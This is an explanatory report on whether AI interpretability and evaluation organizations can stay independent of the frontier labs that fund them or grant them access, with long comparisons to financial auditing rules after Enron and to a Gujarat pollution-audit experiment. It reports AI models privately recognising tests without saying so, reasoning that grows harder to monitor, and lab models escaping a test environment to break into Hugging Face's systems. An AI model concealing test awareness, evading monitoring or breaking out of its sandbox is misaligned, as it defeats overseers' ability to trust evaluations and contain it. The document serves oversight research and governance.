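# Frontier Lab Investment in Interpretability Organizations and the Question of Independence

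## What interpretability organizations do and what can tie them to AI labs

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models and have their own interpretability teams. Smaller organizations outside the labs, including the company Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce, do similar work. Others, such as METR and Apollo Research, mainly test what models can do and how they behave. Some of these outside organizations now assess labs for the public's benefit while relying on a lab, or on people whose wealth depends on one, for money, computing power or access to models. Critics therefore dispute their independence, and the central question is what they could lose by displeasing a lab.

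### Reading a model's activations

A language model converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, before converting them back into words. Nobody can read these lists directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a way to translate them into English. Anthropic trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in a short text, and a second copy to rebuild the original numbers from that text alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the text presumably contains much of the information in the activation.

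Anthropic's researchers tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the translation of its activations at the end of the first already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had planned this rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the translation, turned the edited text back into numbers, and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the change. The edit worked roughly half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

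More seriously, the same method found signs that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. In one simulated test, Claude reads that an engineer is about to shut it down, along with a compromising fact about the engineer. In runs where Claude did not resort to blackmail and wrote nothing about being in a test, the translated activations still contained lines such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In another test, which checked whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic found signs of such suspicion 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model has recognized the test, and a person reading only the output would not have known to discount it.

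The translations can be wrong. One wrongly attributed a phrase about a white jacket to the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore read them for recurring themes and use other methods to look for corroboration. A tie to the lab could bias decisions about how much weight a reading deserves and whether it belongs in a published report.

### Why labs control access

Work of this kind requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that define the model) and activations. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe an intermediate level, grey-box access, in which the evaluator sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. They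 found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Casper and colleagues (2024) had already argued, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors with white-box access can run stronger attacks on a model and interpret it more thoroughly, and that readers cannot properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditor had.

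The lab keeps the weights of a closed model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) knew of no closed model whose provider shows users its internal states, and concluded that outsiders cannot study the mechanisms of such models. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats even a regulator called in after an accident as a black-box investigator, who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get deeper access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, to spend six days on site investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Even then, the investigators could not query the model involved, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recount in *Embedded Assessments for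 Frontier AI*.

Labs have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can retrain a model or examine its safety filters learns how to get around those filters, and could leak what it learns. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think that labs can contain most of this risk, for instance by letting evaluators run white-box analyses through an interface without giving them the weights. That may well address the security concern, but evaluators would still depend on the lab to decide who uses the interface, on which model and for how long.

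Open-weight models are different because the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and examine them. For its Olmo models, the research institute Ai2 also publishes the training data, intermediate versions and training recipes. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used all of these to find out why one stage of training made Olmo more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual training examples that marked the compliant answer as the better one. Goodfire needed nobody's permission to do this, and sceptics can repeat the work. The weights alone would not have been enough, which fits Michaelov and colleagues' caution that questions about the effects of training often require the training data too.

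But a result about Olmo may not apply to Claude or GPT. Transluce planned for this at its founding in 2024, when it proposed to build its tools in public on open-weight models, let others vet them, and only then take them to the labs. Any organization that follows this route eventually needs access from a lab, and that need may be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards present-day safety work partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If tests of outputs catch less, access to model internals becomes more valuable, and only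 the labs can grant it.

### Research, debugging and auditing

An organization with these skills can do research and publish its methods and results for other scientists. It can work for a lab, finding out why a model misbehaves so that the lab can fix it. Or it can audit a lab, examining it and reporting the findings for outsiders to rely on.

Independence matters most in auditing, because people who rely on an audit of a closed model cannot check it themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". The investors, insurers, officials and users who read the result cannot see that information, so they cannot tell if the auditor softened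 a finding. Mistakes in research and debugging are easier to detect. A rival team can download an open-weight model and repeat the research. A lab that pays for debugging discovers a bad diagnosis when the repair fails, and it has little reason to pay for flattery. A research organization that depends on a lab may still avoid awkward subjects, but other researchers can take them up.

One organization may play all of these roles. Transluce's *Governance* page and its menus list research, evaluations and incident investigations, alongside Docent, a product for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that writes standards for their work. The practical argument for combining these roles is that few people can do this work, and someone who has never debugged a large model will probably miss things in an audit.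 The danger is self-review, in which an organization helps a lab train a behaviour out of a model and later audits the same model.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. An organization that can publish freely today but will have no access next year meets only part of this definition.

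Financial auditing, whose independence rules grew stricter after scandals such as Enron, also distinguishes independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if its ties to the audited party do not influence its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would believe that they do not. An evaluator can have one without the other. One who owns shares in a lab might report every bad result faithfully, but outsiders would still have reason to doubt the reports. Another might have no visible tie but privately hope for a job at the lab. Nobody can observe independence in fact directly, perhaps not even the evaluator, so rules mostly concern ties, which outsiders can check if somebody discloses them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research, building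 on earlier studies of auditors, into how conflicts of interest and cognitive biases affect the judgement of AI evaluators.

### The possible ties

A tie is any relationship that gives an evaluator something to gain or lose from a lab. Ties differ in what the evaluator could lose if the lab dislikes a finding, and in whether anyone else could make up for that loss.

| Tie | What an unwelcome finding could cost | Who else could supply it |
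|---|---|---|
| Equity | The lab's money in the next funding round, or the value of lab shares that the evaluator holds | Other investors |
| Fees | The next contract, and any other business with the lab | Other clients, though there are few labs |
| Compute credits | Free or discounted use of models and computers | Grant-makers, or the evaluator's own budget |
| Access | The chance to examine the next model | Nobody, if the model is closed |
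| Donations from lab staff | Next year's gifts | Other donors |
| Funders who hold lab shares | Renewal of a grant | Funders without such shares |
| Movement of staff | A job offer, or the goodwill of former colleagues | Other employers |

A lab that owns a small part of an evaluator usually cannot dictate a report, but a young company expects to raise money again and would not want an existing investor to stay away. If the evaluator or its staff own part of the lab, a finding that lowers the lab's value directly reduces the value of their stake. If a competitor of the lab owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator has an incentive to be harsher. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, raises this concern about Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025 and which OpenAI named as an assessor in 2026. He points out that when two American heart associations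 write medical guidelines, a panel member with a tie to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

The worst fee arrangement is payment that depends on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, rules out such payment for evaluators who work inside labs, along with other significant commercial business with the lab. Even with a flat fee, a lab that chooses its own auditor can choose a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that regulators make companies pay for evaluations without letting them pick the evaluator. That looks like the better remedy, because the lab still pays but can no longer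 withhold the money from a critical evaluator.

Compute credits are easy to overlook because they involve no cash. Adan and colleagues consider whether the provider can take a resource back. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs, but a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider may withdraw them. If an evaluator publishes halfway through a series of tests, the provider could withdraw the credits and leave it unable to pay for the remaining tests.

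Refusing a lab's money does not free an organization from depending on the lab for access. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access, even if nobody censors them. Brundage and colleagues report that labs typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An interpretability organization that lost access could lose nearly all its ability to study a lab's model. A group that tests behaviour could still use the version sold to the public, but that version does not expose the activations that interpretability researchers read.

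A lab would face some consequences for shutting out a critic, which limits the threat. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and an Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance with it each year, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note. But a lab can keep that promise without inviting a particular evaluator back.

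Donations from lab employees are a looser tie. The lab does not decide on them, and the employees who donate may want tough scrutiny more than anyone. But the donors share an employer and often own shares in it, so a report that damages the lab could shrink many gifts at once. Funding from a foundation or rich individual with a stake in a lab creates a similar tie, though an indirect one, since the lab itself gives the evaluator nothing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that most of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to a network with such ties, which grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. His argument reveals a gap in the test that Adan and colleagues apply. A grant that nobody can withdraw protects an evaluator until it expires, but the test does not cover what the funder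 owns or whether the funder will want to renew.

Staff moves threaten the independence of individuals more than that of organizations. Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, as METR itself disclosed. He also cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report evaluating OpenAI. The evaluator had a salary to lose, while the researcher may have risked only the good opinion of former colleagues, which is harder to measure. Sometimes one person has several ties. The chief executive of Guidelight, another organization Bak-Coleman discusses, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran a philanthropic funder's AI programme.

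Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. Scientific journals take a milder approach. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A long ban would exclude many of the people who best know how a lab trains and monitors its models, because most of them have worked at one.

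## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the independence rules for financial auditors

Financial auditors had most of these ties long before AI evaluators did. A publicly traded company must publish accounts audited by an outside accounting firm, so that investors do not have to trust the managers. The company pays the firm. US rules on other ties between companies and their auditors became much stricter after the collapse of Enron, a Houston energy-trading company, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms.

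### Andersen's stake in Enron

Enron used partnerships outside its own accounts to hide losses and debts. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran and profited from some of them. On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It then restated earlier accounts, disclosing billions of dollars in omitted liabilities and losses, as the Journal of Accountancy recounts. In December it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history.

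Andersen kept a whole floor of auditors at Enron year-round. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $52 million, including $27 million for consulting, which made it Andersen's second-largest US client, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*. Andersen had already been lenient with Enron over its 1997 accounts. Its auditors proposed corrections totaling nearly half of that year's net income, then accepted the accounts without them, saying the errors were "immaterial", or too small to matter to investors.

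In February 2001, Andersen's staff met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. Fox News (2015) quotes an email in which one of the accountants summarized the discussion, including Fastow's conflicts of interest and his earnings from a partnership. Those at the meeting estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and concluded that Andersen could manage the risks. Andersen kept the client, even after learning in August that Enron employee Sherron Watkins had raised serious concerns about the partnerships.

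The people at Andersen who were judging whether Fastow's arrangements were tolerable were also forecasting what Enron would pay the firm, and investors did not know about the meeting. This does not prove that the fees bought Andersen's approval, since auditors can misjudge a client honestly and any firm considers income when it decides whom to work for.

In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron, a client that brought in less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. Andersen surrendered its licences, and rivals bought most of its practices. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but Andersen never recovered as an auditor (*Arthur Andersen*, The Washington Times).

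### When silence pays

Linda DeAngelo had described the underlying temptation twenty years earlier, in *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981). A first audit costs the auditor more than later ones, because it must learn how the client's business works. Suppose the first audit costs $1.5 million and each later one $1 million. Over the next five years, the work would cost a new auditor $5.5 million but the existing auditor only $5 million. The existing auditor can therefore charge $1.1 million a year without losing the client. It earns $100,000 a year above its costs, or $500,000 over the five years, ignoring interest. Economists call such a surplus a quasi-rent.

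The surplus persists even when audit firms compete. Firms that foresee it bid low for the first audit, in this case $1 million for work that costs $1.5 million, and recover the loss later. Critics at the time blamed these low bids for compromising auditors. DeAngelo replied that a rational auditor's reason to please the client is the surplus still to come, since the initial loss is already in the past.

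Now suppose the auditor finds a serious misstatement, and the client will dismiss it for reporting what it found. Let V be the surplus from future business with this client, p the chance that someone later exposes the auditor's silence, and C the cost of exposure in damages and lost clients. The auditor gains by silence when

V > p × C

If V is $500,000 and C is $20 million, the auditor breaks even at a 2.5% chance of exposure. At a 5% chance, silence has an expected cost of $1 million, so the auditor does better by reporting. But if the auditor also expects a $1 million surplus from consulting for the client, V rises to $1.5 million and the break-even chance rises to 7.5%. At 5%, the auditor now does better by staying silent, although the misstatement and the risk of exposure are the same.

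Real cases are seldom this stark. A client may tolerate a critical auditor, and the auditor more often chooses between firm and mild wording, or decides whether to insist on a correction. Small concessions are also harder to expose, so p is lower for them.

In a second paper, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), DeAngelo argued that large firms are more trustworthy because they have more clients to lose. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats the spreading of fee income across many clients as the main private incentive for good audits. Andersen's case is hard to reconcile with either argument, because the firm had thousands of other clients and lost them after Enron. Its partners may simply have thought exposure very unlikely. Another possible explanation is that firms leave such decisions to individuals. Enron made up much of the career of the partner in charge of its audit,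 while exposure mostly hurt colleagues in other offices. An organization's independence therefore depends partly on how it pays and supervises the people who do the work.

### Access in place of fees

DeAngelo's argument applies even if V is not money from the client. Imagine an AI evaluator that takes no fees from a lab but values three more years of access to the lab's unreleased models at $12 million, because its grants and recruiting depend on that access. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being invited back after a report the lab likes, and a 60% chance after one that embarrasses the lab. An embarrassing report then costs the evaluator 30% of $12 million, or $3.6 million, in expectation. If a softened report has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the evaluator $20 million, the expected cost of softening is $2 million. The evaluator therefore expects to gain $1.6 million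 by softening its report.

These figures are invented, but they show why it matters how much an unwelcome finding changes the evaluator's chance of being readmitted. If a lab were bound by contract to admit the evaluator for three years, whatever the findings, an unwelcome one would barely change that chance. It also matters whether the evaluator could replace the lost access by working with other labs. An accounting firm can spread its income over thousands of companies, but an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of labs to work with.

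A bad evaluation of a closed model is probably also less likely to be exposed than a bad financial audit. A company with false accounts may eventually run out of cash, and investigators then read the auditor's files. A flaw in a closed model may never cause a visible accident, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. But a small evaluator has little besides its reputation, so exposure could put it out of business.

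Evaluators may also sincerely believe that their presence inside a lab makes its models safer, and that softening one paragraph is justified if it lets them keep their access. An accountant who keeps quiet to save a contract can hardly think that this serves the public.

### SEC Rule 2-01

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, wrote the act's requirements on auditors into its existing Rule 2-01 (17 CFR 210.2-01). The SEC had rewritten that rule in December 2000, with restrictions on shareholdings and contingent fees, so it already covered the more obvious ties between auditors and clients when the Enron scandal broke. Sarbanes-Oxley added rotation of audit partners, a waiting period before auditors may take certain jobs with clients, approval of the auditor's services by a committee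 of the client's board, and tighter limits on consulting.

Under the SEC's (2021) general standard, an accountant is not independent if it cannot exercise objective and impartial judgement, or if "a reasonable investor with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would conclude that it cannot. The first condition concerns independence in fact, and the second concerns independence in appearance.

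Four guiding principles help the SEC apply this standard. It considers whether a relationship

- creates a mutual or conflicting interest between auditor and client;
- has the auditor check its own work;
- has the auditor act as the client's manager or employee; or
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

All four have plausible counterparts in AI evaluation. An evaluator might own lab shares, assess a safety measure it helped design, take instructions from a lab's managers while working in its offices, or promote the lab's safety record.

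#### Shares in either direction

An accounting firm may not hold any direct investment in a company it audits, even a single share. The ban also applies to the audit team, its superiors, other partners in the lead partner's office, and anyone else in a senior post who provides ten or more hours of other services to the client. It covers their spouses and dependants too. Indirect investments are banned only if they are material, and a small holding in a diversified fund is not material. But if the client makes up 20% or more of an undiversified fund's investments, the SEC treats a holding in that fund as a direct investment in the client. Someone who inherits forbidden shares must sell them within 30 days of knowing about them and having the right to sell.

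The rule is equally strict about investment by the client, the closest match to a lab buying shares in an evaluator. An accountant is not independent when the company it audits directly owns part of the accounting firm, or has agreed to buy a part. The ban covers securities of every kind, including debt. The accountant is also not independent if the client's directors or officers own more than 5% of the firm's shares, in their own names or through someone else. The clause has the same wording in the 2026 text of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*.

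The test sets no minimum size for the client's own stake, so a lab that owned 1% of an evaluator would fail it. So would a lab that had signed an agreement to invest but not yet paid. Notes and options also count, and young companies often raise money through notes that later turn into shares. The 5% allowance applies only to the personal holdings of the client's officers and directors. A lab that sold its stake just before the report came out would still fail, because the restriction applies throughout the engagement and the period that the accounts cover.

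The clause, however, covers only an investor that is also the client. If one lab owned part of an evaluator that audited a competing lab, only the general standard would apply. The rule also does little to address indirect ties, such as a foundation that holds lab shares and funds an evaluator. Its closest provision restricts loans to the auditor from shareholders with significant influence over the audited company, but it does not cover grants. Accounting firms are not funded by donations, so the SEC had little reason to write a rule about donors.

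Outside investment in accounting firms was long rare, but private equity firms now buy stakes in them, and one investor may have money in both an auditor and the companies it audits. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, has said the consequences include risks to audit quality and independence (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*). The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has proposed treating an audit firm and the affiliated company that does its other business as one network, with the same independence requirements for both (Mondaq, *AICPA Proposes Significant Changes to Ethics Rules Governing Private Equity Investments*). An AI evaluator that moved its commercial products into a sister company would also raise the question of whether both companies should meet the same independence requirements.

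In 2026, the office of SEC Chief Accountant Hohl was reviewing the agency's auditor independence rules, partly because of private equity and AI. Hohl denied any plan to weaken them (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*).

#### Fees and other services

Auditors may not do bookkeeping for a client they audit, design its financial information systems, value its assets, do its actuarial work or take over its internal audit. These five services are allowed where it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not cover their results, which shows that the restriction is mainly meant to keep auditors from reviewing their own work. Auditors may never make management decisions for the client, recruit its executives, trade its securities, act as its lawyer or argue its case as an expert witness, because these services would make them managers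 or advocates. They may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it.

Distinguishing commercial ties from self-review would also help in assessing the independence of AI evaluators. An organization that sold a lab a software tool for reading agent transcripts would have a commercial tie to the lab, but it would review its own work only if the audit depended on that tool or on decisions the lab had made with it.

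Contingent fees are illegal for any service to an audit client. A fee is contingent if the client owes it only when the auditor reaches a specified result, or if its size depends on the result. The SEC also bars partners on the audit from earning bonuses for selling the client other services, though very small firms are exempt. This rule addresses the problem that a partner's own V may be large even when the firm's is small.

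#### People and appointments

The lead partner on an audit, and the partner who reviews the lead's judgements, must step down after five years and stay away from those roles for another five. Certain other partners rotate after seven years and stay away for two. Firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five publicly traded clients are exempt if a regulator reviews the affected audits every three years. AI evaluators would probably need a similar exemption, because many have only a few people who can lead an assessment. Rotation brings in someone who has less to lose from correcting a predecessor's mistake, but the client can keep the same firm indefinitely.

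An accounting firm loses its independence if a client hires someone to oversee the client's financial reporting who worked on the client's audit in the year before the current audit began. There are exceptions for people who spent ten hours or less on the audit and for emergencies. Someone who leaves the client to join the accounting firm may not help audit any period during which they worked for the client.

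Under Rule 2-01, a firm that audits more than 500 public companies must also require its partners and audit staff to report promptly when they begin negotiating for a job with a client. The firm must then take them off that client's audit immediately and review the work they have done on it. METR disclosed that an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but disclosure alone would not have met this requirement.

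Sarbanes-Oxley moved the power to appoint a company's auditor from its managers to its audit committee, a group of directors who may not work for the company or take consulting fees from it. The committee also sets the auditor's pay and must approve in advance any other services the auditor provides, apart from minor ones. Managers who dislike a finding can no longer replace the auditor on their own, though the committee is still part of the company.

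### Inspection by the PCAOB

Before Enron, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. It must inspect firms with more than 100 publicly traded clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspection raises DeAngelo's p because inspectors may read the auditor's files even if the client never collapses.

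The PCAOB's own funding avoids the conflict of interest it polices in auditors. Most of its money comes from a fee on public companies and securities brokers. The fee totals $306 million for 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). A company cannot choose a different inspector or withhold its share because it dislikes a report.

The PCAOB depends on politicians instead. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. In January 2026 it named four new members, including the chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm Ernst & Young (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back*, 2026). The board's budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1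 million in 2026 and will fall to $350 million in 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). The board has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It still inspects and punishes firms, and in November 2026 it revoked the registration of 97, the most it has ever revoked at once (O'Bannon, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, 2026).

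The PCAOB's latest inspection results are hard to interpret. Its inspectors record a serious deficiency when a firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on a company's accounts or financial controls. Among the four largest firms, they found such a deficiency in 26% of the audits they inspected in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. According to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026), the PCAOB's staff reported a continued improvement in audit quality.

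George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for twelve years, doubts that better audits explain the whole fall. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he points out that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings after firms objected. He admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential. Both the PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant used to work at Ernst & Young, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

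His suspicion may be wrong, but outsiders cannot determine whether it is, and readers of an AI audit are in the same position. AI evaluators have no comparable inspector, although AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard, sets minimum conditions for their work.

### Evidence on consulting fees

The best-known of these reforms, the ban on most consulting, had weak evidence behind it. According to a Cato Institute article, the SEC tried to separate auditing from most consulting in 2000 but failed, mainly because it could not show that consulting compromised auditors. It settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. Those disclosures gave researchers the data to test whether consulting did compromise auditors.

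*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that two signs of managers manipulating profits were more common at companies that paid their auditors more for other services. These companies were more likely to only just meet analysts' forecasts and to have large discretionary accruals. Discretionary accruals are accounting entries that a company records before any cash moves and that a statistical model of the business cannot explain. Share prices also fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees.

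DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They studied whether auditors of financially distressed companies had warned that the companies might not survive. Clients dislike these warnings because they can frighten off lenders, so a compromised auditor should issue fewer. The researchers found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, and concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

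The two results may be compatible. If a company goes bankrupt soon after its auditor expressed no doubts, people notice, so p is high and staying silent is risky for the auditor. Few people will question a generous accrual. From DeAngelo's inequality, we would therefore expect fees to affect accruals more than warnings. However, neither study can show cause. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may be growing or reorganizing, which could produce unusual accruals whoever the auditor is.

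Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, before researchers had agreed on the value of its independence rules. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando later argued in *Auditor Independence and Earnings Quality* that earlier research designs had been biased against finding benefits from such rules, and they reported stronger evidence than previous studies that dependence on non-audit fees matters. Opponents argue that an auditor who also consults for a company knows it better and does both jobs more cheaply. On the evidence of 2002 alone, the case for the ban rested at least as much on appearance as on fact. Appearance is still a reason for the ban, because investors who distrust an audit get little from it even if the auditor was honest.

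### What the rules leave in place

The company under audit still pays the auditor, and the auditor still hopes to keep the work, although the company's audit committee chooses the auditor and sets the fee. Sarbanes-Oxley reduced V by removing most consulting income and increased p through inspection, but it kept the client-pays model. Experiments that change who pays, such as one with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, test that model more directly than any study of consulting fees.

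The rules also do not create more auditors. The four largest firms audit companies that make up about 80% of US stock market value. According to Ho, Hohl has described a complaint from a company's directors that the independence rules left them with no choice of auditor. If evaluators who can examine a frontier model are even scarcer, strict rules could disqualify all of them. That is a reason to train more evaluators and to disclose which rule an assessment breaks, but the conflict of interest can still do harm.

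Financial auditors also have a protection that AI evaluators mostly lack. The law requires a public company to have an audit, and to disclose when it changes auditors and whether it had disagreed with the previous one about the accounts. The company can replace a critical auditor, at some embarrassment, but it must hire another. A lab under no such duty can stop inviting an evaluator without telling anyone.

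Rule 2-01 does not apply to AI evaluators. Together with DeAngelo's argument, though, it suggests six tests for them:

1. Ownership: Does the lab own any part of the evaluator, or has it agreed to buy one? Do the evaluator, its staff or its main funders own part of the lab? For an accounting firm, any direct stake held by a client is disqualifying.
2. Payment: Does the lab choose and pay the evaluator, and does any payment depend on the findings?
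3. Other work: Does the evaluator sell the lab anything else, or would it be assessing something that it helped to build?
4. People: Has anyone on the assessment recently worked for the lab, and is anyone discussing a job there?
5. Future access: What would the evaluator lose if the lab never let it in again, and could the lab shut it out without giving a reason? Rule 2-01 has no equivalent, because the law guarantees that some auditor gets in.
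6. Inspection: Can someone who does not depend on the lab or the evaluator examine the evidence behind the report?

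## The Gujarat audit experiment and other tests of whether payment changes findings

The most direct test of the client-pays model, in which the audited party chooses and pays its auditor, took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited in three seasons each year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers changed this arrangement for about half the factories and checked the auditors' readings against independent ones.

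The existing rules were strict on paper. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid about $480 for an audit (at 50 rupees to the dollar), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

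### What changed in Gujarat

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the industrial regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose the treatment group at random.

| | 240 control plants | 233 treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
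| Fee per audit | About $480 on average | A flat $900; in the second year, $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | None until a surprise round near the end | 20% of readings, throughout |

Staff from engineering colleges took the repeat measurements. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. In the second year, the researchers used these measurements to set the auditors' pay. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

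In the control group, auditors mostly gave the regulator the results the plants wanted. They reported dust from boiler chimneys above the legal limit at only 7% of plants, while the repeat measurements found it above the limit at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

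False reports of compliance were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less common in the treatment group. But 39% of the dust readings from that group's auditors were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

The treatment plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few control plants with extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants that exceeded a limit many times over, so only those plants faced much risk from an honest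 audit.

### Why the experiment does not isolate payment

The experiment changed who paid the auditors, the size of the fee and, later, what earned a higher fee. The plants also lost their choice of auditor, and the auditors knew that someone might check their work. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so the 80% fall is the combined effect of all the changes and doesn't show how much came from ending payment by the client.

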